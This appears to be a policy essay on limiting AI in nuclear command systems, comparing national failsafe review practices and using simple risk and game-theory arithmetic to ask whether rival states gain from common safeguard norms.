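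A ban on automated launch is the easiest clause to accept, since Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch. Su and colleagues' version might be harder to accept. They suggest that the ban may have to cover every platform able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, which could include many future drones, so that states could not escape it by calling a system conventional. Another hard case would be Poseidon, which Su and colleagues describe as an autonomous, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Russia is allegedly developing. If a state displayed or tested such a vehicle, the breach would be visible, which is unusual for a rule on AI.

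The Future of Life Institute's framework includes an air gap, which Kimball also supports, so that warning software has no physical connection to the launch system. The state's own engineers could check this. The gap would stop a faulty program from sending a launch order, but not from misleading the person who sends one. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, argues that the most consequential risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe. A norm limited to launch authority would not address these risks.

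A warning channel free of AI would address them more directly. Taken literally, however, "free of AI" might exclude existing equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* notes that simpler forms of AI are already in use in areas such as early-warning sensors. Saltini distinguishes rule-based software, which has been part of nuclear command systems since the Cold War, from deep learning, the much less predictable technique behind current AI models. A workable clause could exclude machine learning from every stage of one channel, from the sensor to the officer who assesses the data. The Future of Life Institute's idea of a second algorithm with different training data is weaker, because the two algorithms could still share errors, which would make a second alarm much less useful as confirmation of the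 first.

Evaluators could start testing for rare cases by replaying past false alarms, including the training tape of 1979, the changing missile counts of 1980 and the sunlit clouds of 1983. They could then repeat each test under a deadline. Even if a system passed 3,000 varied tests without a mistake, evaluators could be 95 per cent confident only that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar cases. Shanahan has also warned that no current model or simulation can reproduce a whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. Lin's condition that a task should have a clear right answer favours AI for recognising a rocket's heat, which evaluators can score, over AI for judging whether an enemy intends to attack.

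A safe fallback is less obvious. Su and colleagues point to major AI companies' 2024 commitment in Seoul to install what amounts to a kill switch. In a warning system, though, a sudden shutdown during a crisis could look like the start of an attack. Lin's condition that the rest of the system must work without the AI is more demanding and more useful. To meet it, a state would have to keep its older equipment running and have its officers practise with it regularly, even after the AI had worked well for years.

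None of the four publications has a precise rule on software updates. This is a serious gap, because a new version of a model may fail in cases that the old one handled. A clause could require a state to repeat all tests before installing a new version, have two qualified people approve the change, and keep the previous version ready for use. However, other governments would not be able to tell if a state skipped these steps.

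### Design, process and outcome

Most of these clauses are design standards, which require a particular feature, such as two stronglinks or an air gap. A process standard prescribes how a state examines its own safeguards, for example through a failsafe review every five years. An outcome standard sets a maximum probability of an accident and lets each state decide how to stay below it.

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue for an outcome standard, such as a yearly chance of accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000. They expect AI to change too fast for fixed design rules, and think that such rules, including a requirement for a human in the loop, create a false sense of security. Their model is the regulation of nuclear power. In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a large release of radioactive material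 per year of reactor operation. The commission explains the approach with the example of a skydiver whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device.

To estimate the risk, they would trace each chain of failures that could end in a launch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning model reports a non-existent attack once a year. A second system fails to correct 1 in 1,000 of these reports, officers miss 1 in 100 of those that remain, and a leader responds to 1 in 100 of the rest by ordering a strike. The annual risk from this chain is:

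1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10,000,000.

This chain alone brings the risk to the limit. If officers under pressure missed 1 report in 10, the risk would be ten times the limit. It could be even higher if the flaw that caused the second system's error also misled the officers. If all nine states were exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about 1 in 11,000.

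The arithmetic is simple, but nobody has reliable numbers for it. Eighty years without an accidental launch show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the worldwide risk is below about 4 per cent a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *acceptable nuclear risks* estimates that a nuclear catastrophe might happen about once in 100 years, mainly because 1,000 years seems too long and a much shorter interval too short. States would also have to agree on what counts as an accident. If the definition left out launches ordered by a leader who believed a false warning, a state could meet the limit while ignoring what may be the greatest danger.

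Saltini and Pan accept that human and organisational failings are hard to quantify, and that states may find the calculation infeasible. They believe the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. The history of weapon safety supports combining numerical limits with design requirements. Walske's limits gave American engineers a clear goal, but they pursued it through design principles because they lacked the data to rely on probabilities alone. Civil nuclear regulators also kept some fixed requirements and several layers of protection.

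A design standard could require a state to rebuild weapons or keep duplicate equipment, and usually only insiders would know if it had not complied. An outcome standard would require a state to give its analysts access to almost every nuclear secret and let them write down a figure that would be embarrassing if it leaked. A breach of the outcome standard might come to light only through an accident, which the government could still attribute to bad luck.

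A process standard requires less of a state, but the state must still let people who do not run its safeguards look for weaknesses in them. Breaches are also the easiest to see, such as when a government fails to announce a review by the date it promised. But outsiders cannot tell whether a review was honest, so a process standard alone could become a formality.

A core norm could therefore combine a regular review with a few design rules for the reviewers to apply, and leave numerical limits to each state. The following wording is an illustration and does not come from any government:

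> Each nuclear-armed state will ensure that only a decision by its authorised human leaders can lead to the use of a nuclear weapon. It will not treat an attack as confirmed until two independent sources of different kinds agree, and it will keep at least one of them free of machine learning from the sensor to the people who assess the data. It will keep all AI for warning and decision support physically separate from the means of launch. It will test that AI against past false alarms and other rare cases before first use and after every change, and train its staff to work without it. At least once every five years, qualified people who do not run these safeguards will review them. The state will announce the start and end of each review and publish whatever conclusions it can without exposing a weakness.

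## How do nuclear-armed states check their safeguards now?

A regular review by people who do not run the safeguards would be new for most nuclear-armed states, and perhaps for all of them. The United States has held two comprehensive failsafe reviews, in 1990–92 and 2022–24, and Berghofer knows of none in any other country. France and Britain have permanent bodies that look for weaknesses. India relies heavily on keeping its weapons at low readiness, while Pakistan relies heavily on the organisation that manages its arsenal. Russia, China, Israel and North Korea say very little in public about their safeguards.

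Much of the available information comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which is not a neutral observer. As a senator, its co-founder Sam Nunn pressed for the first American review, and NTI worked with Congress to obtain the second. Since 2024 it has supported meetings at which experts and officials from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan discussed the idea of such reviews.

### The Kirkpatrick commission, 1990–92

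Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, chartered a committee of outside advisers under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, while Nunn chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Berghofer writes that Congress mandated the committee's review, but Andreasen and NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review* both attribute it to the administration, with Nunn as its champion.

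According to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), the charter first required the advisers to assess the always/never problem, which is whether the command system could prevent unauthorised use and still carry out a valid order in time. They also had to consider whether to put coded devices on nuclear weapons at sea, whether to fit all American nuclear weapons with devices that could destroy them after launch, and how to reduce the risk of a war started by accident, misinterpretation, terrorism or an unexpected technological breakthrough.

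Three working groups covered security, technology and risk reduction. Five study groups took on narrower subjects: policy and requirements, weapon systems, the command system, remote destruction, and positive control devices. To avoid simply repeating official opinion, the groups heard from experts outside government, used red teams (people who play the attacker) and considered dissenting views.

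According to Andreasen, the commission approved more than 50 steps in 1992, most of which are still secret. The public ones include stricter reliability standards for personnel, agreements between several states to consult after a nuclear incident, and case-by-case transfers of some safety technology to other countries. For relations with Russia, the advisers listed a shared glossary of command terms and talks about taking forces out of service early. The government has withheld all of their paragraph on China.

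The best-documented result is the U.S. Navy's addition of coded control devices to the Trident missiles on its submarines. NTI traced the plan through Pentagon documents from 1994 and 1995 and concluded that the Navy finished the work in 1996 or 1997. The largest Western navy accepted coded locks at sea despite the risk that a submarine might not receive its code. The work took four or five years and spanned a change of president.

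Much less is known about the devices for destroying a missile in flight. The study group examined five options, which it called passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source, but little public evidence shows what the commission recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it. The Pentagon did take steps to clarify its procedures for emergency action messages, the coded orders sent to nuclear forces. At least four of the proposals for reducing risk also appeared in a Pentagon paper of November 1991, while the advisers were still at work, so the proposals may not have originated with them. Outsiders can therefore connect only a few changes to the review, which made more than 50 recommendations.

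### The second American review, 2022–24

For thirty years nobody repeated the exercise. A five-yearly rule would have produced five reviews between 1992 and 2022.

The United States has narrower checks. The Energy Department and the Pentagon certify the safety and reliability of the arsenal every year, most recently for 2025–26, as Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports. Congress also created a council to oversee the leadership's command network, and in 2018 the defence secretary made Strategic Command the single operational commander for nuclear command, control and communications, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon's inspector general examines particular questions. Its *Evaluation of DoD’s Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which is entirely classified, concerned the period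 after a nuclear attack, and so mainly positive control, the ability to use the weapons when ordered. None of these checks covers the whole system from warning sensor to warhead.

In section 1644 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2022, the annual law that sets defence policy, Congress required the secretary of defence to arrange a broader, independent examination of how safe, secure and reliable the country's nuclear weapons and their supporting systems were. The examination was to be modelled on the Kirkpatrick review. Congress cited new threats from cyber attacks, space and information warfare as its reason.

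The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy, said the check on US safeguards would cover the weapons, nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), and the systems that detect and assess an attack. Including warning systems was important because a false alarm can lead a state to use even a perfectly secure weapon.

NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–India Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* summarises a February 2025 meeting in New Delhi, where American participants said that a failsafe review covers personnel security, military practices, the work of the nuclear laboratories, communications and the supply chain for components. It does not depend on any particular nuclear doctrine and leaves strategy to the Nuclear Posture Review.

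This division probably makes a review easier for the armed forces to accept. But reviewers might then find every weakness in the warning system without asking whether the country should be ready to launch on a warning at all. Andreasen's broader definition of failsafe would include that question. Supporters of failsafe reviews have not agreed on what the reviews should cover.

NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) says that the reviewers examined threats from AI, but their findings are secret. The Biden administration declassified none of the review, partly so that other states would not be expected to publish theirs.

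Accounts differ on whether Congress has been briefed on the results. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) states that the review was "concluded in 2024 and briefed to Congress", but does not give the briefing's date or recipients. In October 2025 Berghofer wrote that "it can be assumed" that Congress had not yet been briefed. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's history of the campaign, confirms that the review ended in 2024 but does not mention a briefing. NTI's statement deserves more weight because it is direct and NTI worked with Congress on the law, while Berghofer's is an assumption. They could both be right if the briefing took place after October 2025.

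It is even less clear whether anyone has acted on the findings. The reviewers finished shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, which left their recommendations to his administration. By October 2025 it had not publicly commented on them, and NTI still planned to press for their implementation, according to NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*.

### Two rules for reviewers

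At an online meeting with Pakistani experts in March 2025, Americans with experience of failsafe reviews proposed two working rules drawn from those reviews. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* records the meeting.

The "no double-hatting" rule bars reviewers from also holding an operational post in the nuclear forces. Serving officials concentrate on daily work and often know only one part of the system, such as a laboratory or a branch of the armed forces. Retired officials and outside experts have more time to look for faults that arise where two organisations meet. For example, a warning centre and a communications unit might each assume that the other checks a message for errors.

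This rule does not guarantee independence. A retired commander may be reluctant to criticise a system he or she helped build, and any outsider depends on insiders for access.

The other rule, "ensuring buy-in", addresses that dependence by requiring that people who disclose a weakness know that nobody will punish them and that the information will stay secret. Without this assurance, an officer who had seen a colleague skip a check would have good reason to keep quiet, and the reviewers would learn mainly about faults already in the files. A government would still have to decide what to do if someone disclosed deliberate misconduct, such as giving a code to an unauthorised person.

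At a second US–Pakistani meeting, in May 2026, participants reaffirmed both rules but said that each country should adapt them.

### Reviewing only the AI

The participants in May 2026 also discussed modular reviews, which would examine a single technology, programme or problem between full reviews. A government could use a modular review to try out the method before extending it to the whole system, or to update part of an earlier review. NTI gives an example of the second use: the AI section of the 2022–24 American review, which may already be out of date.

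A module is attractive because it is faster than a full review. It also needs fewer people and exposes fewer secrets, so a government could repeat it whenever the technology changed substantially. Reviewers would still use crisis scenarios and red teams to test how the technology affected everything around it.

AI is an awkward subject for a module because it is hard to separate from the rest of the system. NTI's September 2026 article *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI works across nuclear systems rather than as a discrete piece of hardware. AI could influence leaders through intelligence analysis, cyber operations or targeting without being part of NC3. The article also questions three assumptions that may have guided earlier safety reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers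 can test a technology adequately.

Reviewers who started with a list of the AI programs in the command system could therefore miss a case like Shanahan's example, in which a language model's summary ends up in an assessment for nuclear planners. They would do better to start with the information that reaches a leader and trace each item back to its source, noting every model that had filtered, translated or summarised it. The module would no longer be small, because reviewers would have to examine intelligence agencies and perhaps private companies.

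Finding the right reviewers would also be difficult. The same article notes that few developers of the most advanced AI know how nuclear forces work, and that many people who run those forces or make nuclear policy know too little about such AI. The rule against double-hatting favours retired officials, whose technical knowledge may be out of date. An engineer from an AI company would know the technology better, but would hardly be independent if the company supplied the model under review. A mixed team would probably work best, provided engineers were barred from reviewing their own employers' products.

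### France and Britain

France calls its system the *contrôle gouvernemental*, or governmental control. Its rules, set out in the Defence Code, are designed to ensure that only the president can launch a nuclear strike. They separate the people who would carry out an order from those responsible for the weapons' security. A special gendarmerie, a police force with military status, carries out some of the checks. It does not answer to the chief of staff, so it can assess the forces independently.

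NTI's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* records how French officials described their safeguards system at a meeting in Paris in October 2024. Staff report irregularities too small to count as incidents, and their superiors analyse the reports, because several such irregularities together could start a dangerous chain of events. The government also updates the rules. A presidential decree in February 2024 responded to the growing vulnerability of critical information technology, and another decree in April 2025 tightened control over sensitive work, including the use of subcontractors.

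French members of parliament can question the armed forces minister and the military chief in charge of the system, although the details are secret. French officials were surprised to learn that such questioning is uncommon in other nuclear-armed states.

The participants saw no immediate need for an independent review or a review of their existing review mechanisms, but they thought the French system could be a model for others. It may already have been one, since they agreed that French safeguards had helped inspire the Kirkpatrick review. According to Berghofer, French officials tend to avoid the word "failsafe" because they regard their arrangements as specific to the French arsenal. French has no exact equivalent, so the organisers used a phrase meaning "ensuring the safety of nuclear weapons".

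The British system is more secretive. The fullest public description of it seems to be a 2016 blog post by Rear Admiral John Gower, who oversaw the British deterrent at the Ministry of Defence. The Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group monitors and audits the weapons, infrastructure, operations and procedures, and looks ahead for new threats. Gower was responsible for its annual report on vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2014. He was confident that the group identified every weakness and was independent of "policy imperatives".

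However, the group worked for Gower, who was also responsible for the deterrent. Its members may have had no part in running the submarines, but an American-style panel would have been more independent of the people whose work it judged. Outsiders cannot tell how much this mattered because the reports are secret.

British officials opposed an American-style review when they met the European Leadership Network and NTI in London. According to NTI's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, they argued that the United States has many kinds of nuclear weapon and no regular way of reviewing them all. They said Britain has only one system, which it reviews continuously and the United States checks every year. They accepted that outsiders could in theory "review the reviewers", but feared that this would duplicate existing work.

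The argument from simplicity has since weakened. In 2025 the British government announced that its deterrent would again include an air-launched component. Aircraft, air bases and a new command arrangement would create the kind of boundary between organisations that a reviewer without an operational post is supposed to examine.

Parliament can do little to test the government's confidence, because ministers cannot tell it anything about the review mechanisms. Berghofer found only one recent mention of the subject in Parliament, when Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked whether Britain planned a review like the American one. The officials in London were cautiously interested in more openness.

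### India and Pakistan

At the New Delhi meeting, Indian participants argued that their country's posture already prevents many of the accidents that worry Americans. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it can keep its forces at low alert and its weapons "de-mated", with warheads stored apart from their missiles. A thief or rogue officer who obtained only one part would not have a usable weapon, and a leader misled by a false warning could not launch within minutes.

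De-mating is a safeguard only while weapons stay unassembled, and India might assemble and disperse its weapons in a severe crisis. De-mating is also difficult on submarines, because a crew at sea cannot collect a warhead from a store on land. In March 2025, Pakistani experts raised the region's emerging naval nuclear forces as a possible failsafe concern. In 2026, an opinion article in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, objected that India was now deploying nuclear weapons in a state of operational readiness. This account comes from a rival country, but if it is right, the description given in New Delhi no longer applies to the whole Indian arsenal.

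The Indian participants generally saw value in an independent review of nuclear practices and technical systems. They added that new technologies are at a different stage in South Asia than in the United States, and that nuclear and conventional systems overlap to a different extent. They thought these differences should affect how often a state holds reviews and what kind it chooses. No Indian body is publicly known to have the task of conducting a full failsafe review.

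In Pakistan, the Strategic Plans Division manages the risks to nuclear weapons, while scientists under the National Command Authority, the country's highest nuclear body, are responsible for military fissile material. Pakistan also has a system for combining information quickly after an incident. Participants at the May 2026 meeting noted that only a few individuals see the risks across the whole system from day to day. This limits how many people could leak secrets, but also how many could notice a fault involving several institutions.

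At the March 2025 meeting, Pakistani participants said that only bilateral or multilateral measures could make failsafe arrangements credible. They asked how a state could prove it had completed a review if all the results stayed secret. In March 2022 an Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan, and India blamed a technical malfunction. Sultan (2025) writes in *Nuclear 'Fail-Safe' Reviews and Risk Reduction Approaches in South Asia* that several senior Pakistani officials believed India was testing Pakistan's defences. Officials who rejected India's explanation would be unlikely to accept an Indian announcement that a secret review had found no problems.

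The Americans replied that each government should decide what to disclose. This is a persuasive answer on preventing accidents, since a better Pakistani lock makes a Pakistani weapon safer even if India never hears about it. But the Pakistani participants were more concerned with confidence between the two countries, which secret improvements can do little to build.

The Pakistani position may be softening. The participants in May 2026, who included serving officials, agreed that failsafe reviews could be an important unilateral confidence-building measure. *Failsafe Reviews* (Jaffery, 2026), a commentary published two months later by a policy researcher at the University of Lahore, also presented them as a confidence-building measure. By then, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired. Neither source shows that the Pakistani government has decided to hold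 a review.

### A Chinese word for failsafe

China has not announced a failsafe review either, but Chinese experts have taken part in two of the most detailed discussions of the idea. The Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank, hosted meetings with American participants in October 2024 and October 2025. Current and former Chinese officials attended both.

*Nuclear Fail-Safe*, an article by Zhu (2024), a researcher at Grandview, shows how foreign the idea could seem. It introduces the idea through the 1964 American film *Fail Safe*, named after a safeguard that fails in the story. An error sends bombers to destroy Moscow, and nobody can recall them.

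Participants in the 2024 meeting worked hard to find a Chinese term for "fail-safe". They wanted one based on military language, which they thought political and military leaders would understand more easily than academic theory. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* lists four candidates with English translations. None of the translations clearly covers unauthorised, accidental and mistaken use.

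| Chinese phrase | English meaning given at the meeting | What it could leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 核失控安全 | Safeguarding the loss of control of nuclear weapons | A strike that a leader orders on a false warning |
| 核武器事故后果管理 | Management of the consequences of nuclear weapons accidents | Prevention of any kind |
| 预防核失控 | Preventing nuclear mismanagement or the loss of control | A strike that a leader orders on a false warning |
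| 非刻意核使用安全 | Safeguarding unintentional nuclear use | Deliberate acts by a thief, a rogue officer or a misled leader |

The choice of translation would matter in practice. A Chinese government that promised to prevent "loss of control" could examine its locks and guards thoroughly but leave out the warning software that might mislead its leaders. American officials might believe that both governments had made the same promise. A joint text would be safer if it named the three events separately in each language instead of relying on a single word. The problem was still under discussion in August 2025, when Zhu's paper on Chinese translations of "nuclear failsafe" is dated on APLN's *Junwei Zhu* page.

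The 2024 participants agreed that independent internal reviews, without foreign inspectors, would be valuable for every nuclear-armed state. In 2025 they described the American reviews as "notional templates", and the organisers planned to keep promoting a review in China. In APLN's *A New Push for Nuclear Fail-Safe Measures* (2026), Grandview and the other organisers called for a P5 statement on the subject. This is more engagement than most observers might expect from China, but it comes from experts and from officials speaking unofficially, and does not commit the government.

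### Russia, North Korea and Israel

Berghofer thinks it reasonable to assume that most or all nuclear-armed states have failsafe measures, but little is known about them or about how often governments update them. Even less is known about those of Russia, North Korea and Israel, none of which was the subject of a national meeting in the series. In 2023 Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister who no longer spoke for the Russian government, joined four Western co-leaders of the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group in calling for all nuclear-weapon states to review their command and weapon systems.

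Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly announce a review of their safeguards. North Korea is difficult to engage for a different reason, which is that other governments do not want to appear to accept it as a nuclear-weapon state. Participants in Beijing in 2025 warned that contact with states outside the NPT could imply such recognition. They suggested that either American or Chinese experts lead each approach, depending on which country had the closer relationship with the state concerned. China would be the obvious choice for North Korea.

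### Could one template fit?

The organisers' two rules provide a simple way to compare the national systems, although the public evidence is thin.

| State | Who looks for weaknesses | Are they separate from the operators? | Can people report faults safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Temporary outside panels, plus narrower permanent checks | Yes, for the two panels | A stated principle of failsafe reviews |
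| France | A special gendarmerie and the wider *contrôle gouvernemental* | Partly: the gendarmerie is outside the chief of staff's control | Staff report minor irregularities; legal protection unclear |
| Britain | A permanent group in the Ministry of Defence | Partly: it has reported to the official who oversaw the deterrent | Not public |
| India | No full review body publicly known | Not public | Not public |
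| Pakistan | The Strategic Plans Division and nuclear scientists, each in their own area | No separate review body publicly known | Not public |
| China, Russia, North Korea, Israel | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The American model, a temporary panel of outsiders with access to the whole nuclear system, is unlikely to suit all nine states. Britain opposes it and France sees no need for it. Where only a handful of people know the entire system, the government might regard such a panel as a serious security risk. The American record is not ideal either, with a thirty-year gap and a second report whose fate is unclear.

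Participants agreed more about the purpose of a review. In every country where meetings took place, they discussed safeguards against unauthorised, accidental and mistaken use, accepted that states would organise reviews differently, and wanted each government to control its own findings. They repeatedly cited AI and cyber threats as reasons to re-examine safeguards that had worked in the past.

A common norm could therefore specify the questions and let each state choose who answers them. A government would have to find out which AI systems affect what its leaders believe during a crisis, whether anyone without an operational post has examined the whole chain from sensor to weapon, and whether staff can report faults without being punished. France could assign this work to its gendarmerie and Britain to its permanent group, while Pakistan could appoint retired officers and scientists.

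This flexibility could also let a government declare its existing arrangements sufficient and change nothing. A separate AI module would make that harder, because it would require new work even from states with long-established checks. It would also be easier to start with than a full American-style review, since a government could begin with a single warning program and a small team it already trusts.

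## Do nuclear rivals gain from one another's safeguards?

If a government can meet a norm by declaring its existing arrangements sufficient, it needs a reason to do more. Supporters of a norm appeal to self-interest, arguing that one state's accident can destroy another, so each state's safeguards also protect its rivals. For example, a Russian officer who recognises a false alarm may save American cities. States outside the conflict are also at risk. Tannenwald (2020), in *Life beyond Arms Control*, notes that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could ruin harvests in distant countries by changing the climate, and could spread fallout to China and Southeast Asia.

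Despite this shared danger, states may not need a norm, because each should adopt any safeguard whose benefits to it outweigh the burden, whatever the others do. The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Support for Space Security and Stability* describes stronger national safeguards as unilateral measures that require no negotiation, treaty or verification. That is true of safeguards that impose little burden, but not necessarily of more burdensome ones.

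### What a norm adds to self-interest

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each have a 0.2 per cent chance per year of causing a nuclear accident, and that an accident costs every state 10,000 units, wherever it starts. A safeguard would cut one state's risk to 0.1 per cent. Its yearly value to each of them is:

(0.002 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 10 units.

If the safeguard costs 5 units a year, a state that adopts it without its rival doing the same has a net gain of 5 units a year. A norm might draw attention to such a safeguard, but self-interest is reason enough to adopt it.

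If only one state adopts the safeguard, it spends 15 units and gains 10, a net loss of 5, while its rival gains 10 without spending anything. Neither state will therefore act alone, even though the two states together gain 20 units from each safeguard, more than the 15 spent on it.

| Cost of 15 units a year | State B adopts | State B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| State A adopts | A gains 5, B gains 5 | A loses 5, B gains 10 |
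| State A does not adopt | A gains 10, B loses 5 | No change for either |

The table shows a prisoner's dilemma. Each state is 5 units better off without its own safeguard, whatever the other does. Both would prefer the top left cell, where both have safeguards, to the bottom right, where neither does, but neither state can get there alone.

For two states, then, a norm matters most for safeguards that cost between 10 and 20 units. A safeguard that costs more than 20 is not worth its price even to the two states together. If all nine nuclear-armed states suffered equally from every accident, the upper limit would rise to 90. In reality the harm would be uneven, and the shared interest is strongest between the states that trust each other least. A bomb that exploded in an Indian storage site would hurt Pakistan far more than France, and a missile launched by mistake would do most harm to the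 country it was aimed at and the one that fired it.

The prospect of losing the other side's cooperation might remove the temptation to save the 15 units, though a promise alone does not. Suppose each state values next year's gains at 90 per cent of this year's, and will drop its safeguard if it finds that the other has done so. A state that secretly drops its safeguard gets 10 units a year instead of 5 until its rival finds out, and nothing afterwards. It comes out ahead only if it stays undetected for seven years or more. A review every five years would be frequent enough to prevent cheating, but only if the rivals believed it.

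A safeguard costs money and can also create risks, such as a submarine never receiving the code for its missiles. A government that fears a surprise attack might put the total burden of a coded lock at 15 units, while a more secure government might put it at 5. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1960) pointed out in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a larger budget for the same number of weapons can buy more reliable communications and command procedures.

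One state could also pay part of the other's costs. If A contributed 6 of the 15 units, B would pay 9 for a benefit of 10, and A would gain 4. Schelling (1980) reached a similar conclusion about surprise attacks in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A state can gain by paying to improve its enemy's alert system, because an enemy that is harder to surprise has less reason to strike first out of fear. Schelling compared the two states to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault, and argued that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

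### Suspicion, safety officials and new arsenals

A common standard might also make rivals less suspicious of each other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how each side's fear can increase the other's. His later book illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fear that the other is about to.

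Schelling found that this fear could build up between two people if they were nervous or relied on imperfect warning systems, but not if they were perfectly calculating and knew the basic odds. A state that becomes more afraid of attack may set its warning system to respond to weaker evidence. It then misses fewer real attacks but is more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to make its own warning system more sensitive.

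The process can also work in reverse. Suppose that when one state's accident risk falls, its rival in the example can relax enough to reduce its own risk by half as much. A safeguard that directly cuts A's risk by 0.1 percentage points then lowers B's by 0.05 points, which lowers A's further, and so on. The combined risk eventually falls by 0.2 points. The safeguard is now worth 20 units to each state, so A would adopt it alone even at a cost of 15 units.

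This works only if B notices the improvement and believes it is real. A common standard could help, because B would know what A is supposed to do. Tannenwald expects openness about nuclear forces and doctrine to reduce worst-case thinking, and argues that states need to understand how their rivals make decisions, not where they keep their weapons.

However, a reputation for excellent safeguards makes a real accident look deliberate. If India had been known for meeting a strict international standard in 2022, Pakistani officials might have found it even harder to believe that the missile that landed in their country had malfunctioned.

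A norm could also strengthen the people who argue for safety inside each government. The commander who loses readiness or money because of a safeguard rarely gains the most from it, so a state may reject a safeguard even when it would lose 5 units and gain 10. If other states had accepted a common standard, a safety official could ask why their own country had not met it. This is plausible, but the American record offers little direct support. American engineers and officials developed strict safety limits without a foreign standard to point to, though the armed forces took decades to apply them.

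Armed forces also have their own reasons for caution about AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that militaries want systems that work, and that the difficulty of validating AI is a major obstacle to its adoption by the American military. If so, a norm would mainly protect existing caution from pressure to move faster.

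A written standard might benefit states with newer arsenals in a different way, by giving them a list of failures that others discovered through crashes and false alarms. These states have had fewer accidents of their own to learn from. Tannenwald suggests that the P5, India and Pakistan exchange best practices on safety and security. This would leave out North Korea, which has the newest arsenal of the nine nuclear-armed states and perhaps the most to learn.

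### Why a state might want to seem dangerous

All these arguments depend on a state wanting its rivals to think its weapons are under control, and Schelling explained why it might not. A threat to start a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A state can more believably threaten that a crisis might lead to war against everyone's wishes, which Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance".

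In Schelling's purest example, a state sets up a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on a certain number. The state shows its rival that nobody can stop the box until the rival gives in. The threat is believable as long as the rival thinks the wheel might land on that number, even if it doubts that anyone would choose war. A more familiar version is a person in a rowing boat who threatens to drown both passengers unless the other one rows. That threat becomes believable only when the person starts rocking the boat.

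The idea has been influential. According to Weiner (2023), US military strategy and standard academic texts usually describe deterrence in these terms.

Safeguards could weaken such a threat. Suppose two states dispute an island worth 50 units to each of them, in the same units as before. One puts its forces on alert, which creates a 1 per cent chance of an accidental war in which each side would lose 10,000 units. If the rival expects the alert to continue until it gives way, its expected loss from holding out is 100 units, more than the island is worth, so it gives up the island. If better safeguards cut the chance of war to 0.4 per cent, the expected loss falls to 40 units, and the rival holds out. Schelling noted that "it may degrade the threat to put too much safety in it."

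A state that creates a risk of accident also faces that risk, and its rival may hope that the state will back down first. Even so, a government that expects to be weaker in a conventional war might value its rivals' fear of an accident. Schelling did not expect governments to advertise their own lack of control, so a state that opposed a norm for this reason would probably give another reason in negotiations, such as secrecy or cost.

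Schelling was not recommending badly guarded weapons, and most of the risky moves in *The Strategy of Conflict*, such as sending more troops or introducing new weapons into a limited war, would still be possible with a perfect lock on every warhead. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he stressed that accidents do not cause wars by themselves, because somebody still has to decide to fight. He called for forces that could survive an attack, so that their leaders could wait for better evidence and their rivals, knowing this, could wait too.

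The same article distinguished a system prone to accidents from one prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air might cause more crashes, but it could also reassure a president that some bombers would survive a surprise attack. The accidents at Palomares and Thule later showed how serious the danger of crashes was. A safeguard against one kind of failure can therefore increase the risk of another, and a norm that counted only weapons accidents would not account for that tradeoff.

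Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), draw a sharper distinction between risk and loose control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. The leaders had lost control of these events but could still choose how to respond. A rival has reason to fear that choice, because a frightened or humiliated leader may not make it rationally. In this view, a state can frighten its opponents even if it has excellent locks on its weapons.

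The political scientist Robert Powell, whose work Pauly and McDermott criticise, argued that if both sides' forces could survive an attack and their leaders controlled escalation, only accidents or irrationality would leave anything to chance. Strict safeguards against accidents would then remove one of the two remaining sources of leverage. Pauly and McDermott have the stronger argument for most safeguards, since a weaklink that prevents an explosion in a burning aircraft does not make a president less likely to act in anger. Their argument is weaker for a system that takes the decision away from the president.

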